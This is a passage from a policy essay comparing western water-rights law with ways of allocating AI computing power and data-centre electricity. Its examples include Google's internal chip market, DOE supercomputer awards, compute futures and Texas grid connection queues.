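Google traditionally divided its AI chips among business units and teams every quarter or half year, after long negotiations. These allocations soon go out of date, because a team may need many chips before a conference deadline and few afterwards. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Google built to replace fixed allocations for much of its AI training. The system covers several hundred thousand chips and has several thousand daily users.

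Teams bid for chips with credits, an internal currency. Company administrators give each business unit a market weight, which sets its total purchasing power, and the unit pays for that power in real money. The unit's administrators give each team an income of credits based on the importance of its work. If a unit with weight *W* issues *C* credits an hour, each credit is worth *W*/*C* in the company-wide market, so issuing more credits causes inflation inside the unit without increasing its total purchasing power.

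Engineers submit jobs as they did before and rank them within their team. Software bids for them, although a team can cap the price it will pay for a particular job. About once a minute, the system collects the bids for each type of chip and finds the price at which the teams' demand equals the supply. A team that wants *d* chips and bids *b* credits receives

*x* = min(*d*, *b*/*p*),

where *p* is the price of a chip. In other words, the team gets what it asked for or what it can afford, whichever is less.

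In a hypothetical example, three teams compete for 100 chips. Google then needs 45 of them to handle a surge in user traffic, which leaves 55.

| Team | Chips wanted (*d*) | Credits bid (*b*) | Chips received from 100 (*p* = 1) | Chips received from 55 (*p* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| C | 10 | 30 | 10 | 10 |

Team C bids more than it needs to, so it gets all ten chips both times and pays only 10 credits the first time and 20 the second. Teams A and B each lose half their chips. If the teams held dated rights to the chips they wanted and Team A's right was the oldest, Team A would take all 55 chips.

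Two features of the system nevertheless resemble seniority. Business units keep preferential access to the chips they bought in the past, and their teams pay less than the market price for chips. If a unit owns *s* chips and buys another *z* from the shared supply at a market price of *p*, its teams pay *p* × *z*/(*s* + *z*) for each chip. For example, a unit that owns 300 chips and buys 100 more charges its teams a quarter of the market price.

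Google's services for the public also rank ahead of training, and their managers can take chips back within minutes, much as a senior irrigator makes a call. The managers used to keep large buffers of underused chips because recovering chips from other teams took so long, but now they can lend out much of the buffer. These loans, together with new chips that arrived ahead of schedule, increased the market's supply by at least about 25% throughout a ten-week period.

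### What the market achieved

Sivan and colleagues compared the use of one popular chip type in two pools, each with hundreds of thousands of chips. On average, jobs occupied 93% of the chips in the market pool and 75% in the conventional pool. Opportunistic jobs, which run on spare chips without company priority, took up 5.67% of the market pool and 33.5% of the conventional one. By subtraction, work the company had prioritised filled about 87% of the market pool and 42% of the conventional one.

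The people who built the system made this comparison between two pools at one company. It was not randomised, so the teams in the two pools may have had different kinds of work. Occupancy is also a poor measure of value, since a chip running a pointless job counts as occupied. Somewhat better evidence comes from a period when both kinds of pool received new chips at the same time. Occupancy rose almost at once in the market pool, where low prices attracted users without any general announcement, but lagged well behind supply in the conventional pool.

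The designers considered a separate market for each site, but prices at small sites would have been volatile, and the smaller sites had about 3% lower occupancy than the larger ones. They therefore run one market per chip type across all sites. As a result, in about 10% of cases a team has enough quota but finds the chips in a particular place contested. In about 1% of cases the problem is the chips' layout. For example, a job for 64 chips may need a connected 4×4×4 block when the free chips are scattered. Because prices change every minute, jobs also get interrupted somewhat more often than under fixed allocations.

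The designers wanted to avoid "use-it-or-lose-it" behaviour by giving teams a reason to release chips they didn't value highly. A team that waits for a cheaper week keeps its credits, so it has no incentive to use chips just to protect its claim to them, as farmers do when they over-irrigate to keep their water rights. But a team with large savings could flood the market with credits later, so the system limits each team's bids in proportion to its income. A team must also have enough credits to sustain its bid for two hours.

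### Credits and chip-hours

The same paper argues against giving teams a budget of chip-hours, the obvious unit for a compute right. Suppose two teams share two chips for two weeks. One team values a chip at 1 in the first week and at almost nothing in the second, and the other team's values are the reverse. A system that treats all requests alike gives each team one chip each week, for a total value of slightly more than 1 per team. With credits, each team spends its budget in the week it prefers and gets both chips that week, for a value of 2 per team.

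This example counts only against chip-hours that teams can't trade. If teams could trade them, the two teams would swap weeks and reach the same result. The proof that the market is efficient also assumes that teams can predict their needs and future prices, and that no team is large enough to move the price. The last assumption may be reasonable among thousands of Google engineers, but it would be doubtful in a national market with a few very large developers.

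Credits also give a team less security than a water right gives a farm. Administrators can issue more credits to one team without taking any from another, which Sivan and colleagues count as an advantage. But the number of chips stays the same, so the price of computing power rises and the other teams' credits buy less. Similarly, when a newcomer joins a system of proportional water shares, each existing share yields less water. A company that wanted to promise a team a definite amount of computing power, as OpenAI once did for its safety researchers, would have to add some kind of guarantee.

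Strangers would also find ways to abuse the system. Teams pay only for jobs that run, so someone could request every chip of one type at one site for a job designed to fail as soon as it starts. The bid would raise everyone else's price at no cost to the bidder. This is a little like holding a conditional water right with no plan to build the canal. Google forbids staff to disrupt one another deliberately, but a market among competing companies would need a stronger defence, such as charging for chips that bidders reserve but don't use.

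### Yearly awards on public supercomputers

The US Department of Energy awards time on its supercomputers in node-hours. A node-hour is one hour's use of a node, one of the linked computers that make up a supercomputer. INCITE, the department's largest award programme, distributes up to 60% of the time at the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories, according to its published rules (INCITE, 2024). A second programme, ALCC, distributes 30%, and the directors of the two laboratories' computing centres distribute the rest.

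For 2026, INCITE expected most awards on the two biggest machines, Frontier and Aurora, to be between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours. Two million node-hours is about 228 nodes running all year. Outside scientists judge the merit of each proposal, and technical staff check that the software can use the machine well. In the past, only the best quarter to third of new proposals have succeeded. A project can receive time for up to three years but has to apply for renewal each year. INCITE has refused to renew projects that changed their aims or made too little progress.

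Reviewers for these programmes compare the value of competing uses, which western water courts seldom do. The programmes also limit concentration, as the Colorado mining codes did. According to the DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap*, no project can request more than 2 million of ALCC's 20 million node-hours on Frontier. INCITE reserves 10% of its computing time for researchers who finished their doctorates within the past ten years and have never led an INCITE project.

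An award gives a project hours on the machine but no fixed place in the queue. OLCF's *Computing Policy*, an older set of rules from the Oak Ridge centre, describes the queue on Titan, which the centre has since retired. The software ranked jobs by waiting time, after adjusting it for some jobs. It added 15 days for a job that needed at least 11,250 nodes. A project that had used up its award could keep submitting jobs, but the software subtracted 30 days from their waiting time, or 365 days once the project had exceeded its award by more than a quarter.

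Titan's jobs therefore had something like priority dates, which the administrators adjusted by formula. Running jobs strictly in order of arrival would have left many processors idle whenever a large job at the front of the line was waiting for enough of them to come free, so the scheduler let smaller jobs run on them in the meantime.

### Taking back unused hours

INCITE awards all its hours at the start of the year, so if a project runs short, extra time has to come from another programme or from a project that has fallen behind in using its hours. The centres therefore take back unused hours on fixed dates. The table combines the *Pullback Policy* of ALCF, the Argonne centre, with the ALCC rules in the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*.

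| Programme | Date | Share of award used | Share of unused hours removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE (January–December) | 1 May | Under 10% | Up to 30% |
| | | 10–15% | Up to 15% |
| | 1 September | Under 10% | Up to 75% |
| | | 10–33% | Up to 50% |
| | | 33–50% | Up to 33% |
| ALCC (July–June) | 1 November 2026 | Under 10% | 25% |
| | | 10–25% | 15% |
| | 1 March 2027 | Under 25% | 50% |
| | | 25–50% | 25% |

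The older Oak Ridge policy has the same INCITE thresholds and calls the lost hours "forfeited". In its example, a project that has used 50,000 of its million awarded hours by 1 May can lose 30% of the remaining 950,000, or 285,000 hours. Argonne decides each INCITE case after talking to the project's leader, and ALCC projects can ask for an exemption.

The department's computing centre in Berkeley, NERSC, compares each project's use with the project's own plan. A notice from NERSC (2024) set out that year's rule, under which a project lost half the difference between its planned and actual use. A project with 10,000 hours that planned to use 2,500 in the first quarter but used only 1,000 would lose 750 hours. The centre changes the amounts each year, but the practice is old. Verdier (2005), in *redistribution of underutilzed allocations June 7*, announced that NERSC would take half the unused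 balance of any project that had used less than 10% of its award.

NERSC redistributes computing time because many projects have more than they will use, while others have almost run out. Near the end of the first quarter of 2024, more than half of its projects had used less than 8% of their awards, and over a fifth had used nothing. NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* tracks awards on its GPUs, the type of chip most used for AI. By 1 October, 23.9% of projects had spent at least nine tenths of their initial award, while only 39.7% were on pace to spend that much by the end of the year.

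Forfeiture works much faster at computing centres than in water law, and usually takes only part of an award. One reason is that the centre runs the machine and records every job. At NERSC, forfeited hours return to a reserve, and government programme managers choose who gets them, whereas forfeited water passes to the next users in line.

### Do researchers rush to spend their hours?

A deadline for using an award could encourage researchers to run jobs they don't need, but the evidence that this happens is indirect. NERSC says that moving hours between projects shortens queues later in the year, which suggests that work would otherwise pile up then. In March 2025, NERSC announced its next round of cuts (Gerber, 2025, *NERSC Allocations Reductions on April 16, 2025*), and a physicist forwarded the notice to his group with a reminder that they would lose any time they didn't use.

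After the reminder, the group evidently still didn't use its time fast enough to keep its award. *Allocation transfer notification for hadron* (Orginos, 2025) reports that in October NERSC removed the project's remaining 94,463 node-hours. These messages show that researchers know about the threat, but not how many jobs they run just to protect an award.

Another message illustrates the problem of the farmer who saves water. Alex (2025), who manages an award for the GlueX physics experiment, told colleagues that they had improved their software settings and needed far fewer hours than planned. They had used 86,000 of the 200,000 node-hours awarded for 2025 and finished the main work. For 2026 they received 50,000, well below their request. Alex assumed the low use was part of the reason, though NERSC's letter gave no reason.

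If he was right, the centre's decision was sensible, because a group that needs fewer hours should get fewer, especially when others are waiting. But groups have less reason to improve their software if the savings lower their next award. Colorado's courts partly avoid this problem by counting consumptive use, but there is no equally simple way to measure how much computing a piece of research needed.

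A gentler rule can limit the loss. At EMSL, another federal research laboratory, unused hours expire in blocks, but EMSL promises in *Lack of Use* that a project will never have less left than if it had used its award at a steady rate. Halfway through the year, a project that has used 20 of its 100 hours can lose up to 30 of its remaining 80, leaving 50 for the second half.

### Public programmes for AI

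Some governments now offer computing power for AI research. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) cites the National AI Research Resource in the United States and EuroHPC in Europe, which pool publicly funded capacity. He classes such programmes with commons, meaning shared resources that their users help to govern. The idea comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist whose evidence included irrigation communities that had managed their water for generations.

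One of Ostrom's criteria is that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. The Department of Energy's awards don't clearly meet this criterion. Researchers can send suggestions to INCITE, but the directors of the two centres make the final decisions. New Mexico's acequias come much closer to meeting it.

Public awards are also small by the standards of commercial AI. NERSC's 2026 call for AI projects offered each successful applicant up to 10,000 node-hours at first, on nodes with four A100 chips each. That is enough to run between four and five of these older Nvidia chips all year. Even the smallest of the five developers in the earlier table was using the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of newer chips. A public programme could try out rules for compute rights, but at its present size it couldn't supply the largest training runs.

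### Renting, reselling and hedging

Companies that need a dependable supply can reserve capacity through long-term contracts with cloud providers. The customer commits to pay for a set amount of capacity over a set period, and the contract specifies what the provider must deliver. In *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, Salmon (2025) called this market "almost entirely bespoke". A customer describes what it needs and the provider names a price, which makes offers hard to compare. Buyers may also be unable to resell capacity they no longer want.

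By late 2026, start-ups were reselling surplus capacity through negotiated deals. The founders of OneChronos and Auctionomics, two firms that design markets, told Salmon they were planning an exchange based on combinatorial auctions, in which buyers bid for packages of goods. A company could offer one price for a month on new B200 chips and a slightly lower price for more hours on older H100s, and the auction would find the best match across all the bids. Google's designers also considered this kind of auction but preferred a simpler system, because engineers would find a single price easier to understand.

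Other firms have focused on the risk that rents will change. In August 2026, CME Group (2026), which operates large US exchanges, announced futures on the rental prices of H100 and B200 chips. It planned to begin trading on 5 October, subject to regulatory review. Each contract represents a month's rent for one chip and follows an index from Silicon Data, a firm that collects chip prices. *CME and Silicon Data to launch compute futures on October 5* (Srinivasan, 2026) describes a race among exchanges to offer such products.

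Suppose a start-up expects to need an H100 for a month next spring, or about 730 hours, and buys a future at $2.50 an hour. If the rent rises to $3.00, the start-up pays a cloud provider $2,190 instead of $1,825, but gains the $365 difference on the future. If the rent falls, its loss on the future offsets what it saves on rent. Either way, it knows the cost in advance, provided that its own rent moves with the index, which it may not. Silicon Data's chief executive, quoted in New Kerala's *CME Group and Silicon Data Launch First Compute Futures Market*, said prices could vary dramatically between providers, regions and types of contract.

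A future on a price index does not reserve a chip. If every provider is sold out, the start-up has some extra money but still can't run its model. Speculation is also less of a worry than in water law, because a speculator in index futures keeps no chips from anyone. Salmon argues that such traders are essential because they take on risks that builders of data centres want to shed. Someone who bought up long reservations just to resell them would be closer to the Vidler company.

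### Priority, forfeiture and transfer

The table compares these arrangements with a Colorado water right.

| Arrangement | Who comes first in a shortage? | What happens to unused capacity? | Can the holder transfer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado water right | The holder with the oldest date | Ten years' non-use creates a presumption of abandonment | Yes, but a change of use needs a court's approval |
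| Google's marketplace | Teams that bid more get more | Others can use the chips within minutes, and the team keeps its credits | Changing prices move chips between teams |
| Supercomputer award | Jobs that have waited longest, with adjustments | Officials can take part of it back within months | Officials reassign hours between projects |
| Long-term cloud contract | Depends on the contract | The customer usually keeps paying | Sometimes, by negotiation |
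| Compute future | Nobody, since it gives no claim to chips | Does not apply | Yes, on an exchange |

Take-back rules are most useful where holders lose little by keeping claims they don't use. A farmer with an old water right and a physicist with a free award of computing time are both in this position, so an official has to take back what they leave unused. At Google, a team that doesn't use chips saves credits for later, and a company with a cloud contract pays for idle servers until it finds someone to take them. In both cases, the price partly replaces forfeiture by encouraging holders to give up capacity they don't need, and nobody has to decide whether a use is worthwhile. A government that gave away compute rights would probably need either a take-back rule or an annual fee.

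None of these arrangements permanently ranks users by the date they started, and there is little reason to do so for short-lived claims. Supercomputer users don't pay for the machine, so they can accept an award that lasts only a year. A company planning a data centre needs assured access for longer, as a canal builder did with water. Such companies now get it by owning chips or signing long contracts, but this protects them only to the extent that they can afford the computing power and their suppliers keep their promises.

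## Can water rules decide which data centres get electricity?

A company that has secured its chips still needs electricity to run them, and in the busiest parts of the United States it may wait four to eight years for a large new grid connection. In *Allocating Electricity* (2026), law professors Klass and Owen argue that regulators could shorten the wait by borrowing from western water law. They would let big new data centres connect at once, provided the utility can cut their power in a shortage.

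### The duty to serve

American utilities usually have a monopoly over an area, and in return they must serve everyone in it. They must also keep enough capacity to meet peak demand, so a utility normally connects a large new customer only when it can reliably supply that customer and all the others. Water law, by contrast, lets newcomers join an over-claimed stream at their own risk.

The duty to serve caused little trouble while demand was flat. From 2005 to 2020 American electricity consumption grew by about 0.1% a year. Data centres have changed this because each one is so large. When the Electric Power Research Institute surveyed 25 utilities in 2024, none had supplied a data centre of more than 500 megawatts, but 60% had received a request for at least that much. Meeting one such request can use up a region's spare capacity, and everyone behind it in the queue then waits for new power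 plants or lines.

If a utility builds power plants for a data centre that never arrives, ordinary customers may have to pay for them. Utilities have limited reason to worry about this, since they generally earn a profit on what they build and can pass the cost on.

### Connect first, lose power in a shortage

Klass and Owen call their scheme "demand-side connect-and-manage". Texas already treats new power plants in a similar way. It connects them quickly, and their owners accept that they may be unable to sell all their output when there is too much electricity. Under the proposal, large new users would accept that they may not get all the electricity they need when there is too little, and could protect themselves against that risk by trading.

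Utilities would still have a full duty to serve households, small businesses and existing customers. Large companies can judge the risk of losing power and buy protection, while most households can't. Politicians would also be unlikely to support a plan that exposed voters to blackouts. Blackouts helped end the career of California's governor, Gray Davis, in 2003.

Large users would be ranked first by type of contract and then by date. Suppose three data centres need a combined 1,100 megawatts on an afternoon when only 800 are available to them. One has a firm contract, which promises steady supply, and the other two have cheaper interruptible ones.

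| Contract and date | Megawatts wanted | Supplied by contract, then date | Supplied by date alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, 2029 | 400 | 400 | 100 |
| Interruptible, 2027 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Interruptible, 2028 | 400 | 100 | 400 |

The third data centre could move some of its work to another site or run on batteries. It could also pay a demand-response company, which gets other customers to use less power at that moment. Klass and Owen compare this to a junior water user who arranges to buy water from a senior one in dry years.

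Shortages might be fairly rare. *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), a Duke University study by Norris and colleagues that Klass and Owen cite, estimated that the American grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand, about a tenth of its present peak, if the new users gave up 0.25% of their electricity over the year. The cuts would total about 85 hours a year and last 1.7 hours each on average. For a data centre that runs steadily, 0.25% is about 22 hours of full power, which spread over 85 hours means an average cut of about a quarter of its supply.

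These averages assume that users share the cuts. The same study found room for 126 gigawatts if the average cut rose to 1%. If users with the latest dates lost power first, the first 76 gigawatts would still lose only 0.25%, and the last 50 would lose about 2.1%. This rough calculation treats the country as a single grid, but it shows the same pattern as the three-farm example.

Klass and Owen expect priority to be easier to enforce on a grid than on a river. Grid operators already measure flows closely and coordinate supply from a central control room, whereas a water commissioner may have to drive to each headgate. Electricity is also easier to trade, because it travels over a much larger network and a sale has fewer side effects on neighbours. But power lines have bottlenecks, so cutting off the newest user may do little to relieve a shortage elsewhere. A grid would therefore need an exception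 like the futile call in water law.

"Western Water Law as a Model for Tradable Rights to Computing Power" also argues that insecure rights encourage invention. Urban Southern California, which relies on relatively junior water rights, has done far more to recycle and trade water than most of the San Francisco Bay Area, where senior rights are more common. The paper reports finding no systematic study of the question, and the two regions differ in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence that data centres would respond similarly.

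### When regulators ranked gas by its use

Natural gas is the article's other precedent. In the 1930s and 1940s, pipeline companies with spare capacity started selling gas cheaply to factories under interruptible contracts, which let the companies cut off supply. Customers without a backup fuel generally paid more for firm supply. Interruptions were so uncommon that the cheaper service was nearly as good as firm supply for much of the year.

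After a Supreme Court decision in 1954, the Federal Power Commission had to regulate the prices that producers charged interstate pipelines. It eventually set ceilings based on 1950s costs, which left producers with little reason to find more gas for that market. Gas ran short, and by 1972 the pipelines had no interruptible deliveries left to cut. Cuts to firm customers grew twentyfold between 1970 and 1976.

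In 1971 the commission asked each pipeline company for a plan to divide the shortage. Some companies proposed to cut everyone by the same percentage, and others to rank customers by what they used the gas for. Two years later the commission made ranking by use national policy, arguing that contracts "do not necessarily serve the public interest". Homes and small businesses had the highest priority because they needed heat, followed by larger businesses with firm contracts. Interruptible customers came last, and the biggest of them lost their gas before the others. No group was cut until the groups ranked below it had lost all their gas.

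Gas users challenged the plans in court. In 1972 the Supreme Court had upheld the commission's power to rank by use, but lower courts repeatedly rejected the way it used that power. In 1974 a federal appeals court sent back one plan because the commission had assumed, without enough evidence, that interruptible customers had other fuels available and put their gas to inferior uses. A second court reached the same conclusion in 1975. In 1978 judges found that the commission's successor, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), lacked the facts to tell whether another plan would protect the uses it ranked highest.

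Congress lifted price controls on gas producers through laws passed in 1978 and 1989, and FERC required pipeline companies to carry gas for anyone who paid the standard rate. When a pipeline is full today, the pipeline company allocates space according to its contracts. Interruptible customers lose space first, starting with those who pay least, and firm customers share any further cut in proportion. A firm customer can also resell capacity it doesn't need through a programme called capacity release. These sales go through the pipeline company, under rules on public posting and bidding that make secret deals harder.

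Klass and Owen conclude that contracts and resale are a better model for electricity than judgements about social value. The history of natural gas supports this conclusion only in part. Price controls caused much of the 1970s gas shortage, and the present system took shape as those controls ended. It has not been tested by a nationwide shortage like that one. States also still put some uses ahead of others in emergencies, regardless of contracts.

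The court cases point to a narrower problem with ranking by purpose. A regulator can easily tell a house from a factory, but to rank one factory above another, it has to know what equipment each factory has and whether it could burn oil instead. The commission lost in court after guessing at these facts.

Ranking data centres by the work they do would be harder still. Klass and Owen consider the most tempting case, a rule that always cuts off cryptocurrency operations first, and conclude that it would probably not be worth the effort. They think utilities and regulators are poorly placed to judge which kinds of data processing matter most. Their scheme therefore ranks by purpose only to protect households and other small users. A data centre that ran safety tests would have the same priority as one that generated advertisements, if their contracts and dates were the same.

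### The queue in Texas

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had counted requests for more than 438 gigawatts from large users by June 2026, nearly 90% of it for data centres (ERCOT, 2026). By August the figure was about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’*).

ERCOT used to study these requests one at a time. Each new project changed grid conditions and could force engineers to redo the study of a project ahead of it in the queue. An early place in the queue was therefore less secure than an early water right, which later claims don't reduce.

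State regulators approved a replacement on 18 June. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) describes a one-off round called Batch Zero, which considers eligible projects together:

1. Projects whose earlier studies meet certain standards keep the capacity that those studies gave them.
2. ERCOT works out how much more the grid can carry and divides it among the other eligible projects. A project may get all it asked for, part of it, or nothing until a later batch.
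3. Developers learn how many megawatts they can have in each of the first six years, and have 30 days to sign a connection agreement.
4. By about June 2027, developers must post financial security and prove that they control the land they need.
5. ERCOT publishes a final plan for new power lines in autumn 2027.

Dates matter less within a batch, but developers still disputed the cutoffs. ERCOT proposed 4 March 2026 as a cutoff in its rules on existing studies. The data centre company Crusoe asked for 1 June, while Satoshi Energy and Engie asked for 10 July.

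Texas has also adopted part of what Klass and Owen recommend. Developers will be able to use some of the grid before all the new lines are ready if they agree to let ERCOT reduce their power when local lines are overloaded. This option will start after ERCOT updates its systems, which it expected to take 8 to 12 months. Separately, a 2025 state law allows utilities to order users above 75 megawatts to cut their demand or switch to backup generators when power is short.

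Governor Greg Abbott soon intervened in Batch Zero. On 3 August he ordered an audit of data centres in the queue before any more could connect. ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026) reports that developers must disclose their owners, tax breaks, and use of power and water, and that Abbott wanted ERCOT to refuse any project that failed. By mid-September ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centres (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*) and hoped to finish by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

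### Claims on power that nobody will use

Much of the 474 gigawatts will probably never be needed. ERCOT and the data centre companies agree that many projects lack financing or tenants. Developers also apply to several utilities at once but build in only a few of those places. According to a press report that Klass and Owen quote, even Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google propose several times as many projects as they are likely to need.

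A data centre developer with no tenants resembles the Vidler company, which had no firm buyers for its water. California's water rights also far exceed its supply, but the excess claims don't change the size of its rivers. Speculative requests for electricity, however, distort the forecasts that grid planners use to decide how many lines to build. ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026) says that recent ERCOT forecasts implied Texas would have to more than quadruple its energy production in six years, though ERCOT itself said the forecasts were wrong.

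Requirements for financial security and proof of land partly serve the same purpose as a diligence hearing in water law. ERCOT planned to reserve capacity in future studies for projects that met their financial commitments by the deadline, according to *ERCOT Develops New Batch Study Process for Large Load Interconnections*. These conditions are quick to check, but they mainly test whether a developer has money, so a rich speculator could pass while a small company with a real customer might fail. The *Vidler* rule tests for an actual user, which is closer to what a grid planner needs to know.

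Ohio has relied more on price. The utility AEP Ohio stopped approving new data centres in 2023 until it had new terms for them. Under rules the state approved in July 2025, data centres above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the electricity they expect to need each month, even if they use less. A company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 60 pays for 85, so hoarding is expensive and no official has to decide whether a request is sincere. But Klass and Owen point out that minimum payments weaken the incentive to save power. This company would pay no less if it cut its use from 85 megawatts to 60.

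PJM, the grid operator for Ohio and many other eastern states, proposed in 2025 to offer large new users a service that it could curtail, in some cases without their consent. Many commenters said that this would exceed federal authority and intrude on the states' authority. In December the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered PJM to offer both firm and interruptible transmission to large users beside power plants. Courts have not yet settled the limits of federal regulators' authority.

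Texas and PJM have moved towards interruptible service, but neither has copied the water rule that the newest user always loses supply first. Klass and Owen would apply that rule among users with the same type of contract. They admit that it would encourage companies to build early to get an earlier priority date, though they expect the effect to be modest. That seems right while cuts are rare. If the grid became as crowded as in the 126-gigawatt case, the newest data centres would lose about eight times as large a share of their power as the oldest, and an early date would be worth more. Some of the world's largest companies would then have a strong reason to contest the order of cuts in court, as gas users did in the 1970s.

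## How does computing power differ from water?

Klass and Owen could borrow water rules for electricity partly because a utility delivers the same electricity to every customer. Those rules fit computing power less well because private companies build most of it, its units differ, and the supply has been multiplying every year. Some of these differences would make dated rights easier to run than on a river, but others remove the reasons for having them.

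### Machine time and its results

Computing power is rival, meaning that one person's use can leave less for everyone else, because a chip can do only so much work at a time. Digital files are different because people can copy them at almost no cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how governments could regulate AI through its hardware, groups compute with private goods. Engineers can make a chip serve many people at once by processing their requests in batches, but this raises the limit without removing it. As on a river, the rivalry matters when the resource is fully used. If a quarter of a company's chips are idle, one more job takes nothing away from the other users.

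Unlike water, the results of computing are non-rival. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), an algorithm or a research finding can use it without taking it from anyone else. Owners can keep these results secret, but they are hard to control once they are public. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

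A right to machine time can work much like a water right, because the hours its holder uses are unavailable to others. But a market in such rights will tend to neglect work whose results benefit everyone. Suppose a new test for dangerous behaviour in AI models takes $1 million of chip time to develop and would be worth $300,000 to each of ten developers. The test would be worth $3 million in total, yet no developer would pay for it alone. A research group that published the test could not charge for it, so if the group held a tradable compute right, it could earn more by selling the hours to a company that keeps its results to itself.

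Rivers have a similar problem, because a flowing stretch benefits every angler on it. Colorado eventually let a state agency hold rights, on the public's behalf, to water that stays in the river. On this point the comparison with water supports a public reserve of computing power, at least for research that its authors publish. Publication also saves chips, because ten developers who each built the same $1 million test in secret would spend $10 million in total.

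The results can be copied freely, but using them can still take computing power. A safety method that checks every answer a model gives, for example, needs chip-hours each time it runs. If a reserve supplied chip-hours only for the research, developers would have to supply the chip-hours to run the method, and they might decide not to.

### Exchanging one chip-hour for another

Water varies in salt and silt, but a farmer can usually treat one acre-foot from a ditch as equal to the next. Chip-hours are less interchangeable. The H100 equivalent, the unit used in the earlier table of developers, measures only a chip's theoretical 8-bit performance, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million units. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls this measure an imperfect proxy for real performance.

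The error can be large. Epoch AI has also built an index of how well chips run AI models, which accounts for memory and communication between chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li used this index to measure capacity for AI agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold, so by this measure the average unit of computing power became about 77% more useful for agents. Two people with rights to the same number of H100 equivalents could get very different amounts of work out of them, depending on which chips they received.

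A right to 10,000 chips in one building is worth more to some users than a right to 1,000 chips in each of ten buildings, because some jobs need a connected block of chips, as Google's engineers found. Epoch AI notes that more capacity at a single site also makes it easier to train more capable models. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Contracts also restrict how computing power can be used. Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) points out that the two developers may be unable to switch that capacity to research.

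Computing work is much easier to move than water. An acre-foot of water weighs more than 1,200 tonnes and needs pumps to go anywhere but downhill. Hagerty's study of California suggests that transport costs would limit trade even if the legal costs disappeared. A computing job consists of code and data, which a network can carry to another state. Google's internal market covers more than a hundred data centres, according to Sivan and colleagues. Neither Anthropic nor xAI had to move any machines when Anthropic rented xAI's data centre in Memphis.

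This freedom has limits. Large datasets take time to copy, and people who use a chatbot want quick answers. A government may also restrict who uses its country's chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

On a river, a senior holder who makes a call can get water only from juniors upstream. Computing power also has an advantage over water here, because the operator of a network could take chips from the most junior user anywhere on it. But the call would be futile if that user's chips were too old or too scattered for the senior's job. An operator could reduce this problem by creating a separate class of rights for each type of chip, much as Google sets a separate price for each, but every additional class would have fewer buyers and sellers.

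### Sales without return flow

Unlike water diverted to a farm, a used chip-hour leaves nothing for others to reuse, so a holder with 100 units could sell all 100. The farm in the earlier example could sell only the 60 acre-feet that its crops consumed. Nobody would have to reconstruct decades of past use or plan how to replace late-season flows. These tasks cause much of the delay and expense in Colorado's water courts, so avoiding them is probably the greatest advantage compute rights would have over water rights.

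Sales of computing power can still affect outsiders, mainly through prices. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's July to September 2026 bill for computing power and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion. In May, Epoch AI had named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause of that year's 30% rise in rental prices. Sevilla expected a shortage to make the most capable models more expensive and to push everyday users towards smaller ones.

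The no-injury rule would not help these people, just as it did not help the shopkeepers of Crowley County, because it protects the amount and timing of a neighbour's water but not its price. A large developer could also buy up capacity to keep it from rivals, or a sale could shift demand for electricity from one town to another. Competition authorities and utilities could deal with these effects without examining every small trade. But a sale that turned safety compute into ordinary compute would need its own review, as a change of use does in Colorado.

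### Capacity that cannot wait

Computing power can't be stored, whereas a reservoir can hold a wet year's water until a dry one. If 100 chips stand idle for a weekend, those 4,800 chip-hours are lost.

Suppose a user has a right to 20 units a month and a project that needs 100 units in May. With a reservoir, the user could save the water from January to April and add May's supply. With chips, the user would have to lend out 20 units a month for four months and collect 80 in May. This works only if the borrowers have capacity to spare then. If they all face the same May deadline, the user holds a claim for 80 units that nobody can supply. The operator of such a system can let users save claims, but has to limit how many come due at once, as Google does with its credits.

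Computing power cannot be stored, which weakens the case for using water law as a model. In Tarlock's account, the big federal reservoirs did more than the law to make western water rights dependable. Compute rights would have no such reserve behind them, so shortages would directly affect junior holders.

Operators can partly make up for the lack of storage by delaying work. Sivan and colleagues point out that training tolerates interruptions much better than services for the public do, so an operator can pause it during a surge in demand and resume it later. A team can also train a model in a quiet month and keep the weights, although it will still need chips to run the model.

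An idle chip-hour benefits nobody, whereas the next farm or the fish can use water that an irrigator leaves in the river. The case for putting unused capacity to work at once is therefore stronger than in water law. The holder need not lose the right, however, because the operator can lend the idle chips to someone else and return them within minutes. This arrangement also removes the temptation to run worthless jobs just to protect a claim.

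### Private chips that wear out

Western courts could treat rivers as public partly because nobody had built them. Companies pay for chips, which weakens both the legal and the economic case for priority. Leonard and Libecap found that priority encouraged investment in ditches, whose builders needed a secure claim to water they did not own. A company that builds a data centre already owns the chips inside it and can disconnect other users, so it does not need a priority date to protect its investment.

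Priority could still encourage investment by people who depend on someone else's machines. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest users, are in this position because cloud partners own virtually all of the computing capacity they use. But they have contracts and can negotiate for whatever security they are willing to pay for. A dated right would add more security for a university laboratory or a team inside a company, which has less bargaining power.

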